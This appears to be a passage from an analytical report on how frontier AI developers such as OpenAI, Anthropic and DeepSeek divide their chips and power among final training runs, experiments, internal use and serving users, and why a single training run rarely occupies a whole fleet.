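A company behind the frontier can see which ideas worked for the leaders, so in principle it can skip many of the experiments that led to them and use more of its compute for final training runs. If so, final runs should take a larger share of its development compute than of OpenAI's.

MiniMax fits the prediction, but Z.ai does not, because Z.ai's 12.3% is hard to distinguish from OpenAI's 9.6%. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's higher figure would be similar to Z.ai's. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. Olmo 3 is also evidence against the prediction. The Allen Institute is well behind the frontier and used other models' outputs in training, yet more than four-fifths of its chip-hours went to development, even before counting data generation.

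Followers can sometimes copy a leader's method within months, but they still need experiments, because knowing that a method works does not give them the details. *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that a small academic team came close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. Several competitors followed OpenAI within months of its announcing its first reasoning model. Leaders can also copy followers, particularly those that publish their models.

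A follower can also train on a leading model's answers, a practice loosely called distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to do this. The follower then needs less computing to generate data, because the answers come from chips in Anthropic's fleet that were serving Claude. But it may also need a smaller final run, since Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a developer reach similar capabilities with several times less computing. When both experiments and final runs shrink, the ratio between them can rise or fall. A follower whose final runs use a low share of its computing may therefore still be saving a great deal by copying.

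The question matters less for the largest developers. They are close enough to the frontier that they must find many methods themselves, and OpenAI's figure of around 10% is a better starting point for them than MiniMax's.

### The claim that power splits into equal thirds

In 2025 Epoch AI wrote that AI power demand was "split roughly equally between training, experiments, and inference". That would give training about a third of the power, which appears to conflict with the estimate that final runs took 7% of OpenAI's computing budget.

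The two statements use "training" differently. Epoch AI made the equal-thirds statement in a summary of its white paper with EPRI. EPRI cites the same kind of accounts for OpenAI that underlie the 2024 estimate: $3 billion to train models, $2 billion for inference and $1 billion of amortised research computing. With the research figure doubled, as in Epoch AI's estimate, training comes to 43% of the total and research and inference to 29% each. These shares are roughly equal thirds, and Epoch AI's description probably came from these accounts.

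Epoch AI separately estimates that final training runs cost about $0.5 billion, a sixth of the $3 billion that OpenAI's accounts list for training. The other $2.5 billion presumably paid for trial runs and unreleased models, and perhaps for data generation, depending on how OpenAI classifies its costs.

| OpenAI's computing in 2024 | Approximate cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs of released models | $0.5 billion | 7% |
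| Other spending under "training" | $2.5 billion | 36% |
| Research | $2 billion | 29% |
| Inference | $2 billion | 29% |

The "training" third is several times the power used by the largest run. Even the 7% covers all the final runs of the period, not only the largest.

The split into thirds also applies to a particular time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between development and inference in 2025. If final runs still took a tenth of development compute that year, they used only about 5% of OpenAI's total compute.

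## Serving users and running models inside the company

Serving users took about half of OpenAI's spending on computing in 2025 and about 40% of Anthropic's. Anthropic's share fell to under a third in the first half of 2026, even though its revenue was 14 times higher than a year earlier. Chips that are serving users cannot train a model, so serving limits how much of the fleet the largest run can occupy. However, these shares measure spending rather than chips in use, and company accounts count some inference as research.

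### From tokens to megawatts

The power used for serving depends on how many tokens the models produce and how much energy each one takes:

average serving power = output tokens per second × energy per output token

The number of chips a developer must have ready depends on the busiest hour, so it is higher than the average load requires.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published unusually full figures in its *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* (2025). Over 24 hours in late February 2025, its models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. They ran on an average of 227 servers and a peak of 278, each with eight H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At 1,450 watts per chip, including shared equipment, serving used 2.6 MW on average and 3.2 MW at the peak.

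DeepSeek uses an estimated 1.35 joules or so per output token, including the energy for reading the input. At that rate, a million output tokens per second would need about 1.35 MW. DeepSeek's true figure is probably lower, because the estimate uses rated power. Energy per token would be higher for a developer with a larger model and lower with newer chips.

Each token of output takes more energy than a token of input. A chip can process all the tokens of a question together, but it has to read the model's parameters again for each token of the answer, as it does when generating attempts in RL. Operators therefore batch requests, producing the next token for many users in one pass. Reading the parameters takes the same energy for one user as for fifty, so larger batches use much less energy per token, though each user may wait longer.

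Batching helps less with long conversations because the chip also has to read stored data about each one, and conversations can share this data only if their inputs begin with the same text. Storing the results of earlier processing saves work when the same input comes back, such as when a user asks a second question about a long document. DeepSeek took 56% of its input tokens from such a store.

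Prices show a similar pattern. Anthropic charges five times as much for an output token as for an input token for each of three current models listed in Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*. Its Fable 5.1 costs five times as much per token as the smaller Sonnet 5.5. Prices also reflect competition and profit, so these ratios are only a loose guide to energy use.

The number of users is a poor guide to serving power, because the amount of work each user generates can vary widely. A chatbot may answer a question in a few hundred tokens. An AI agent, which works through a task in many steps, may call a model hundreds of times as it reads files, runs tests and corrects mistakes. Sacra points out that spending on agents can therefore grow faster than the number of users.

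### Spare capacity in quiet hours

DeepSeek runs its models on all its available servers during the day. At night, when demand falls, it moves some of them to research and training. On the day it described, serving used an average of 51 fewer servers than at its peak, leaving about 18% of the peak capacity available for other work.

Facebook, now Meta, did something similar with ordinary servers. *Sustainable AI* (Wu, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2022) reports that during off-peak hours the company could free as many as a quarter of the machines running its website for offline training and other uses.

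The evidence for Anthropic is indirect and does not show how many of its chips are idle at night. Anthropic sells batch processing at a discount to customers who can wait for their results, which lets it move some work out of the busiest hours. It has also built software that assigns jobs to different kinds of chips at different cloud companies, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. It has a strong reason to keep its chips busy. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that 70% of its infrastructure contracts by value are non-cancellable, so Anthropic pays for that capacity whether or not it uses it.

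Spare serving capacity is better suited to work that can stop when users return in the morning, such as small experiments, data generation and generating samples for an RL run. A pretraining run is harder to fit in because its chips work in step, and it would have to gain and lose thousands of them every day. Spare serving capacity therefore adds to development compute without necessarily making the largest run bigger.

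### The disclosed splits

The table lists the published splits in order of date, with everything other than serving counted as development.

| Developer and period | What the figures measure | Serving | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2019–2021 | Energy for machine learning | 60% | 40% |
| Facebook, about 2021 | Power capacity for AI | 70% | 30% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Estimated spending | 29% | 71% |
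| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | Spending | 5% | 95% |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | Spending | 21% | 79% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Computing, from reported figures | about 50% | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Estimated spending | 40% | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Spending | about 27% | about 73% |

The Google and Facebook figures are now mainly of historical interest. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) reports Google's energy use during one week in April of 2019, 2020 and 2021. Machine learning used 10–15% of the company's energy each week, and about three-fifths of that went to inference. The measurements covered research and testing as well as products.

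Wu and colleagues put the split of Facebook's power capacity for AI at 10% for experiments, 20% for training and 70% for inference. Capacity set aside for serving is partly idle outside busy hours, so serving's share of capacity tends to be higher than its share of energy. If Facebook's serving equipment averaged 60% of its capacity and the rest averaged 90%, inference would have taken 61% of the energy, almost the same as at Google.

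Both companies ran models for products that billions of people already used, such as search, translation and the ranking of posts. Both papers also describe a time before ChatGPT, so their splits are a poor basis for estimating how a frontier developer uses its chips today.

OpenAI spent more on development in 2025 than in 2024, even though development's share of its computing spending fell from much more than half to half. Epoch AI reports that the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, which implies about $17 billion in 2025. An even split puts development and inference at a little over $8 billion each. Compared with the 2024 estimates, spending on development rose by about two-thirds, while spending on inference roughly quadrupled.

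Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on development compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. The first figure is Anthropic's spending on training its models, as reported by The Information. The second comes from a reported gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion. Gross margin is the fraction of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, so those costs were 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. Treating all of them as computing probably overstates inference somewhat, because direct costs usually include other expenses, such as payment fees.

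Epoch AI's two figures add up to $6.8 billion, about 8% less than the total implied by Anthropic's later disclosures, which is close for an estimate based on leaked projections. Sacra puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense at $4.38 billion for the first nine months of 2025. Tully reports that in the fourth quarter Anthropic took in 67 to 69 cents of revenue for every dollar of infrastructure cost. Revenue that quarter was about $2.04 billion, so the cost was about $3 billion and the year's total about $7.4 billion.

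### Anthropic's 2026 listing documents

The most recent breakdown of a large developer's compute spending is based on the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026, before going public in November. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*). Most of that went to research and development, and an estimated less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

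Anthropic's cost of revenue for the tokens it served to customers was $2.4 billion, or 27% of its compute and infrastructure total (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). That leaves about $6.5 billion for development and any other uses.

Kahn also gives $9.7 billion as the cost of computing and infrastructure for research and development. That figure must include other expenses, because it exceeds the computing total for the whole company. It is probably the full research and development expense, including salaries and share awards. Dividing $9.7 billion by the sum of the two figures therefore gives a development share of 80%, which is too high.

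The $2.4 billion probably covers all of Anthropic's direct costs, because subtracting it from revenue of $16.3 billion leaves a gross margin of 85%, the figure in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. If the $2.4 billion includes payment fees or customer support, the computing used to serve customers was less than 27% of the total. If Anthropic counts the cost of serving people who don't pay as marketing, the share used to serve all users was more than 27%.

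The split also depends on how a company counts chips that do both jobs. It can count toward serving only the hours when a chip handles users' requests, or all the capacity it keeps ready for the busiest hour. At DeepSeek, the second method would have counted 278 servers toward serving instead of 227, or 23% more. If Anthropic uses the first method and its demand varies as much as DeepSeek's, switching to the second would raise the amount counted as serving from $2.4 billion to $2.9 billion, or 33% of the total, leaving about two-thirds for development.

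Serving's share of Anthropic's computing bill fell over the year by more than these uncertainties. Kahn reports that the cost of serving customers rose 135%, which implies it was about $1.02 billion in the first half of 2025, or 44% of the bill at the time. The rest of the bill grew about fivefold over the same year.

Revenue grew far faster than either. For each dollar it spent on serving, Anthropic earned about $1.14 in the first half of 2025 and $6.80 a year later. More efficient models, fuller batches, cheaper chips, more expensive products and a change in accounting could all have contributed. An estimate of serving power based on revenue growth would have been about six times too high.

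For the third quarter, only Anthropic's total compute and infrastructure cost is available. Sacra puts it at $9.863 billion, which brings the first nine months to $18.808 billion. If serving still cost about 15% of revenue, it came to $2.5 billion, or about 25% of the third-quarter total. But Anthropic attributed a fall in its profit margin mainly to $5 billion of short-term computing at higher prices. If it bought much of that to meet customer demand, the serving share was higher.

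The expensive contracts also make third-quarter spending a poor guide to power use. Spending on computing was about 75% higher than in the second quarter, but some of the increase came from higher prices rather than more chips.

Converting the first-half split from dollars to watts changes it only a little. If Anthropic pays the same for every chip, and serving peaks 21% below rated power and development 3% below, as in the cloud measurements by Patel and colleagues, serving's 27% of the spending would be 23% of the power at peak. The true share is probably between 23% and 27%, because much development work is also inference and draws power in the same way.

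### Models that cloud companies serve

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude, Anthropic's family of models, through their cloud services. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through these services, according to Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*. They criticize Anthropic for not disclosing how much it pays each company or earns through each. The same companies also rent chips to Anthropic for its own use, so outsiders cannot easily separate the payments in each direction.

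The chips behind these sales could arguably be left out of Anthropic's fleet, since Anthropic may be unable to switch them to research. As a rough calculation, suppose 40% of the $2.4 billion that Anthropic spent on serving in the first half of 2026 paid for chips that its cloud partners control. Excluding those chips would cut the computing bill by about 11% and reduce serving's share of it from 27% to 18%. A training run that used 25% of the full fleet would use 28% of the smaller one. This calculation assumes that serving costs are proportional to revenue, which is a weak assumption because customers of the cloud marketplaces may use different models from Anthropic's direct customers.

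For OpenAI the adjustment goes the other way, because Epoch AI's estimate probably leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models. If half of OpenAI's own chips served users in 2025, adding Microsoft's chips at the high-end figure of a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet would raise the serving share to 60%. Comparing OpenAI's 50% with Anthropic's 40% for that year may therefore understate the difference.

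Comparing developers' revenue per megawatt also requires that they record sales through cloud partners the same way. Anthropic records the full price that customers pay its cloud partners as revenue and treats the partners' cut as a sales and marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. A company that recorded only what it received after the cut would report less revenue for the same tokens and electricity.

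### Models that work for their own developer

A developer also runs its models for its own use. When an AI agent writes code for Anthropic's researchers, the chips do the same work as when it writes code for a customer, so power readings can't be used to distinguish the two. Accountants record the customer's job as a cost of revenue and normally record the researchers' job as a development cost.

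The "serving" column in the table therefore covers only part of inference. Serving customers took 27% of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026. If half of its development compute in that period went to generating data, producing attempts for RL and running agents for staff, inference of all kinds would have taken about 63%. The one-half share is hypothetical, but an RL run can easily use more chips to generate attempts than to update the model.

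Anthropic uses its own models heavily. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, says the company merges more than 80% of its production code through Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, the core business plan. Neither source gives the number of chips this work uses, and a large share of the code does not necessarily mean a large share of the power.

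Published figures are available for one internal job. According to Sacra, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had used 210 million tokens in 21 hours while searching biological data, work that helped identify an enzyme system. A customer charged Fable 5.1's output price for every token would have paid $10,500. Anthropic's computing bill averaged $107 million a day in the third quarter, so even at that price the job would have equaled about 0.01% of the average bill for 21 hours.

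Everyday use by staff is probably small as well. Customers' tokens cost Anthropic an average of 15% of their price in the first half of the year. At that rate, tokens for 1,000 employees who each used $1,000 worth a day at customers' prices would cost the company $150,000 a day, or 0.14% of its computing bill. Internal use would take a noticeable share of the fleet only if large numbers of agents worked without waiting for people.

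Romeo Dean wrote the *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Dean expected the leading developer to shift computing away from pretraining and serving customers, and towards later stages of training, data generation and automated research. Dean forecast that by the end of 2027 the company could use about 6% of its computing to run about a million copies of a superhuman model, each at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words per second.

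Spending at the two largest developers with published figures only partly fits the predicted shift. Serving took a smaller share of Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, as the forecast would suggest, but a larger share of OpenAI's in 2025 than in 2024. Neither company publishes a figure for automated research, so Anthropic's extra development compute may have gone mostly to larger training runs or more experiments.

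The enzyme search was far smaller than what Dean described. Its agents used about 3 tokens per second each, partly because an agent spends time waiting for searches and programs to finish. About 3,600 jobs of that size would have had to run around the clock to take up 6% of Anthropic's computing bill in the third quarter, again assuming that tokens cost Anthropic 15% of what customers pay. The 6% remains untested, because Anthropic may be running many more agents than it has described and the forecast's date is still a year away.

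Automated research could affect power use more through the experiments that agents start than through the tokens they write. Each agent in the enzyme search used about 220,000 tokens, which would take 0.08 kilowatt-hours at DeepSeek's 1.35 joules per token. A single server with eight H100s uses up to about 8 kilowatt-hours in an hour of demanding training, around 100 times as much. A frontier model may need several times more energy per token than DeepSeek's, but even one short experiment can still easily use more electricity than the reasoning of the agent that starts it.

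## Why one run does not take the whole fleet

There is no public sign that any developer uses its whole fleet for one training run, although finishing sooner would be valuable. A run that uses a quarter of the fleet for 100 days takes the same number of chip-hours as one that uses the whole fleet for 25 days. But some chips have to keep serving users, researchers need others for experiments, and many of the rest would be of little use to the run. The fleet also keeps growing after the run starts, so the run's share falls even if it keeps the same number of chips.

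### The balance between training and serving

A developer can get better answers by using more computing to train a model or to produce each answer, and to some extent one can replace the other. A small model trained on extra data can match a larger one that needs more computing to run. A weaker model can sometimes match a stronger one by reasoning for longer, or by making many attempts and keeping the best.

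In Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, Ege Erdil argues from this trade-off that a developer should use similar amounts of computing to train a model and to serve it. A simple version of the argument assumes that

performance = Tᵃ × Iᵇ

where T is the computing used for training, I is the computing used per token served, and the exponents a and b measure how much each contributes. If the model will serve N tokens, the total bill is T + N × I.

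Suppose the developer raises T by 1%. Performance rises by about a%, so the developer can cut I by about (a/b)% and leave performance where it was. The change costs 1% of T and saves (a/b)% of N × I. As long as the saving exceeds the cost, it pays to shift computing into training, and when the cost is greater it pays to shift it back. The cheapest split is the one at which they are equal:

T ÷ (N × I) = a ÷ b

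As a rule of thumb, Erdil assumes that ten times as much training lets a developer use a tenth as much computing per token. A developer that used 1 unit of computing for training and 100 for serving users could then use 10 for each, giving users the same quality with 20 units instead of 101.

The exchange rate differs between techniques. The table lists ranges from a 2023 survey by Villalobos and Atkinson, which Erdil reproduces, and the share of computing that would go to training if each range applied throughout.

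| Technique | Change in training | Opposite change in inference | Implied training share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, more data | 16-fold | 5-fold | 37% |
| Tree search in games | 40-fold | 40-fold | 50% |
| Many attempts, costly to check | 10-fold | 28-fold | 59% |
| Many attempts, cheap to check | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold | 67% |

None of these splits comes close to giving all the computing to either training or serving. But the argument does not determine an exact split, because moderate departures from the most efficient one require little extra computing. With equal exponents, a developer that put 80% of its computing into training instead of 50% would need only 25% more computing in total for the same performance. At 90%, it would need 67% more.

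For his own check, Erdil used a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or some 36 trillion a year. Training takes about three times as much computing per token as inference, so training a model on 10 trillion tokens takes about as much computing as generating 30 trillion. Later spending estimates are further from this rough balance, with OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 costing about a quarter as much as its inference.

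The formula leaves out experiments, which mostly improve later models and so don't naturally count toward the compute for any one model. If a developer used equal amounts of compute for final runs and serving, and final runs were a tenth of development compute, final runs would take one-eleventh of its total compute, or 9%, compared with half if experiments were left out. The estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was 7%.

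Competition can raise or lower the amount of training each model gets. A developer trying to have the best model may train it beyond the point that minimizes the combined cost of training and serving. But rivals also make models obsolete sooner, so each model serves fewer tokens. With equal exponents and a fixed level of performance, the cost-minimizing amount of training grows with the square root of the number of tokens served. If a model lasts four months instead of a year and serves a third as many tokens, that amount is only 58% as large.

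Rapid growth raises the share of computing that goes to training, because the developer trains a model before most of its users arrive. If the computing needed for serving will triple by the time the new model takes over, a developer that matches training to that future load will use three times as much computing for training as for serving today. Erdil acknowledges that this argument assumes the developer predicts the future load correctly. He also notes that developers could reach a point where more training no longer reduces the computing needed for serving.

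Even if training and serving use equal amounts of computing over a model's life, training can need much more power while it is under way. Suppose training lasts 100 days and serving lasts a year. During the run, training needs 3.65 times as much power as serving, or 78% of the two combined. The economic argument makes it unlikely that training will use far more computing than serving over several years, but one run could still use most of the fleet for three months.

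### Experiments during a run

Researchers prepare the next large run while the current one is under way. In the hypothetical 1 GW fleet, serving would take 270 MW if it used the same 27% share as at Anthropic. A 250 MW run would then leave 480 MW for experiments and other development. If the developer instead gave the run all 730 MW not used for serving, it might finish in 34 days instead of 100, and research would have no power until then and 730 MW for the remaining 66 days. Research would get the same number of chip-hours over the 100 days either way.

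A developer that gave its whole fleet to one training run for a month would lose research time. Researchers choose many experiments based on earlier results, so they could not make up for a month without chips by running everything at once afterwards. OpenAI has about 300 research projects, and most of its research staff would have too little work during that month.

The run in progress also depends on experiments. During pretraining, other teams test the RL methods and training tasks that the model will need next. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) points out that trials on a bigger model take more compute, partly because the model has to attempt the tasks in each trial. A larger final run can therefore increase the number of chips needed for experiments while leaving fewer available.

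Suppose a team wants to run 30 trials, each using 1% of the computing of the final run. If the computing for the final run doubles, the computing for the trials doubles too, unless the team runs fewer trials or uses smaller models, whose results may not hold at full size. A developer that skips trials to enlarge the final run risks finding a fault only after months of computing.

### Chips that work together

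Fernandez and colleagues found that adding chips to a run does not shorten it proportionally, because the chips spend more time waiting for one another. Engineers can reduce this lost time, partly by having each chip process more data between exchanges with the others. But beyond some point, processing more data before each model update adds little learning.

Mixed hardware makes the problem worse. An A100 does roughly a third as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as an H100. If a run divides its work equally among 90,000 H100s and 10,000 A100s, the H100s spend two-thirds of their time waiting, and the whole group does about as much as 33,000 H100s. The run would go nearly three times as fast without the A100s. Dividing the work unequally avoids most of the loss, but the run would be only about 3% faster than with the H100s alone, and the developer may not think that is worth the engineering.

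Large fleets contain several generations of chips because developers keep using old ones after buying new ones. When Altman said that OpenAI would have well over a million chips online by the end of 2025, Epoch AI thought the total plausibly included A100s, H100s and the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200. Anthropic's fleet is more varied, with chips designed by Amazon, Google and Nvidia that need different low-level software and are networked differently. If a fleet had 40% of its power in one chip family, 35% in another and 25% in a third, a pretraining run confined to one family could use at most 40% of the fleet's power, even if no other work needed those chips.

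Faults matter more as a run grows, because in an ordinary pretraining run one broken chip can stop all the others. Suppose each chip causes an interruption once in five years. A run on 10,000 chips would stop about every four and a half hours, and one on 200,000 chips every 13 minutes. Developers keep spare chips ready and save the model's state often, and they can design the software so that most of the run continues when one part fails. A set of smaller, separate jobs needs much less of this work.

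Serving and experiments are easier to spread across a scattered fleet than a large training run is. One server or a small group can answer users without waiting for chips elsewhere, and a small experiment can use whatever older machines are free. If the developer's best chips can do any job but its older ones can handle only serving and experiments, it makes sense to reserve the newest large cluster for the biggest run and use the rest for everything else.

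### A growing fleet

Most developers fix the approximate size of a run before it starts, while their fleets grow every month. If the run keeps the same power and the fleet grows g-fold a year, then after t years

peak share = s₀ × g⁻ᵗ

where s₀ is the share at the start. The table applies this to a run that starts at 25%.

| Fleet growth per year | After 100 days | After six months | After a year |
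|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 21% | 18% | 13% |
| Threefold | 18% | 14% | 8% |
| Fourfold | 17% | 13% | 6% |

A 100-day run ends before the later columns apply, but they show the share the developer's next run would use if it were no bigger than the last. If the developer's power triples in a year, about the rate at which OpenAI's grew in 2025, a second 250 MW run a year later would start at 8% of the developer's power. The first run's share would average about 22% over its 100 days.

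If the power of the largest run grows r-fold a year and the fleet's power grows g-fold, the run's share is multiplied by r/g each year. EPRI projected that the power of the largest runs would grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year. If the fleet's power triples each year, the share would fall by between 3% and 27% of its value annually, so a share of 25% would become 18–24% after one year.

The gap was wider for many of the best models of 2023 to 2025. According to Epoch AI, most of them used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4, although GPT-4 was by then two and a half years old. If a fleet's computing capacity tripled every year, it would have grown almost 16-fold in that time, and a run three times the size of GPT-4's would have taken less than a fifth of the share of the fleet that GPT-4's run took.

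### What can raise the share

A new cluster can reverse much of this decline for a few months. It typically has thousands of identical chips on one network, and no users or research projects depend on it yet. If a developer with a 1,000 MW fleet adds a 400 MW cluster and gives all of it to one run, that run starts at 29% of the enlarged fleet. Developers add large clusters in steps, so the peak share can jump when one opens and then fall until the next one opens.

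A forum comment on *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* predicted that the 1 GW campuses due in 2026, each for a single company, would lead to models trained with more compute. A campus that size makes a larger run possible, but the developer may divide it among several runs. SpaceX, for example, was training seven models at Colossus 2 within months of opening its first cluster there.

Developers can also raise the limit on a run's size by spreading it across several sites, as Google has done with Gemini. RL raises the limit further because the chips that generate attempts can be older and farther away than those that update the model. An RL run can therefore use chips that would slow a pretraining run, so a largest run that relies heavily on RL could take a larger share of a mixed fleet.

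Even with these changes, whether a developer wants a bigger run depends on what the extra computing would achieve there compared with more experiments, more RL or more computing per answer. OpenAI's choices since 2024 are the best-documented example of how that comparison can change.

### Why GPT-5's final run was smaller

GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less computing power to train than GPT-4.5. Each earlier GPT generation had used around 100 times as much as the one before. Epoch AI attributes the change to post-training, which is all training after pretraining and in recent models is largely reinforcement learning.

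Until about September 2024, pretraining typically took 100 times as much computing as post-training. Then researchers developed the methods behind reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. With these methods, tripling the post-training budget improved performance at least as much as tripling the pretraining budget. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the methods allowed a tenfold cut in pretraining for the same performance. In its example, a model that needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could be matched with $20 million and $2 million, about a ninth of the original cost. The dollar amounts are illustrative, and the saving varies by task.

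OpenAI could have used the new methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5 and got an even better model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the training data and the computing power for experiments. RL needs large collections of tasks with reliable ways to score the attempts, and building them takes months. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently beating OpenAI's at coding, and the public had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since 2023. OpenAI therefore put as much post-training as it could into a smaller model.

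This explanation relies on outside estimates because OpenAI has not published the training compute for either model, but it fits the spending figures. Epoch AI cites projections that OpenAI's spending on development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. If the final run had cost the same in both years, its share would have fallen by 44%. The run got smaller, so its share fell further. OpenAI had more chips, and it got more from using them on other development work than on a bigger final run.

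Epoch AI did not expect this to last. By one estimate, developers could increase the computing used for reasoning training tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of the computing used for pretraining, it would match pretraining after eight months. Tripling it from there would roughly double the computing for the whole run, so developers could no longer make large gains with little extra computing. In September 2025 Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training computing than GPT-4.5, though it warned that shortages of good data and RL tasks could prevent this. It also noted that "training compute" becomes hard to define when a larger model generates the data for a smaller one.

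### Did GPT-6 use more?

OpenAI has not said how much computing it used to train GPT-6, but it has published a record of how well its models predict text after pretraining. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) measures this by log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. This is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all the tokens in a test text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower number means better prediction.

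The test text came from OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the research organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This means the typical probability a model gave the correct token rose by about 2% a year at first and then by 17% a year. At the later rate, loss would fall by about 0.12 in nine months, more than it fell in the previous three years.

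Individual models show the same break. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and that GPT-5.5 was close to GPT-4.5. GPT-6.2 was far ahead of all of them, and an unreleased internal model was even further ahead. The flat stretch before GPT-6.2 supports Epoch AI's account of GPT-5, since OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years without much improvement in pretraining.

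A return to larger pretraining runs at OpenAI would explain the later drop, but the drop does not show how large any such runs were. Raschka says he would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without that, outsiders cannot tell whether the drop came from a larger run or from better training.

Better data and methods can lower the loss a good deal. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public data sets and designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing needed for a given result 12-fold, and better designs reduced it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold over six years, or nearly twofold a year. At that pace, a developer could get about three times as much from the same computing in the 21 months between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2. This comparison is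 loose because Patel and Han scored their models on benchmarks instead of loss, and their largest runs used about a ten-millionth as many operations as a recent frontier run.

GPT-5.5 matched GPT-4.5's loss more than a year later, so if OpenAI's efficiency improved at all in between, GPT-5.5's pretraining probably took less compute than GPT-4.5's had. The evidence for a larger run therefore comes only from models after GPT-5.5.

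In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer attributes the drop to both size and method. The writer argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its research continued and its fleet grew. It solved the problem around March 2026 with a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together. OpenAI could then use the accumulated methods and chips in several progressively larger runs, which may have overlapped. The writer infers a gap of five to six months between Spud and the model behind a later mathematical result, perhaps GPT-6.2. Very large runs take three to four months by outside estimates, so there was time for another one.

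The writer infers this from public remarks and does not claim to be certain of it, but it agrees with the growth formula. A developer whose fleet grows for two years while its runs do not has room for a sudden increase in run size. If the new runs overlapped, however, each may have used a moderate share of the fleet even while training as a whole used a large one.

The acceleration could also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord has raised this concern and that OpenAI concedes its test text is small, but doubts that this explains the result. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so unless OpenAI corrected for the change, the chart may understate progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That would exaggerate the flat stretch but would not by itself produce the drop in 2026.

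*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) stresses that pretraining loss also leaves out the effect of RL. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), GPT-4o and o3, a reasoning model, had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from RL. GPT-6 could therefore have used more total computing than GPT-4.5 even if its pretraining had been no larger.

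Epoch AI's forecast was probably right. It would be wrong only if better data and methods accounted for all of the improvement in loss and GPT-6's RL was also small. Neither seems likely, given that OpenAI has far more chips than it had when it trained GPT-4.5.

A larger run does not necessarily use a larger share of the fleet's power. If the power of OpenAI's fleet kept tripling every year, it grew almost sevenfold in the 21 months between the releases of GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2. GPT-6.2's largest run would then have needed about seven times the power of GPT-4.5's to use the same share.

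### When a large run ends or is put off

When pretraining ends, chips become free, but the new model needs some of them almost at once for RL, then for testing, and then to serve its first users. Experiments that had been waiting can use the rest.

Postponing a run frees chips in much the same way. On 30 November 2026, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to recover "some (but far from all) of the delay".

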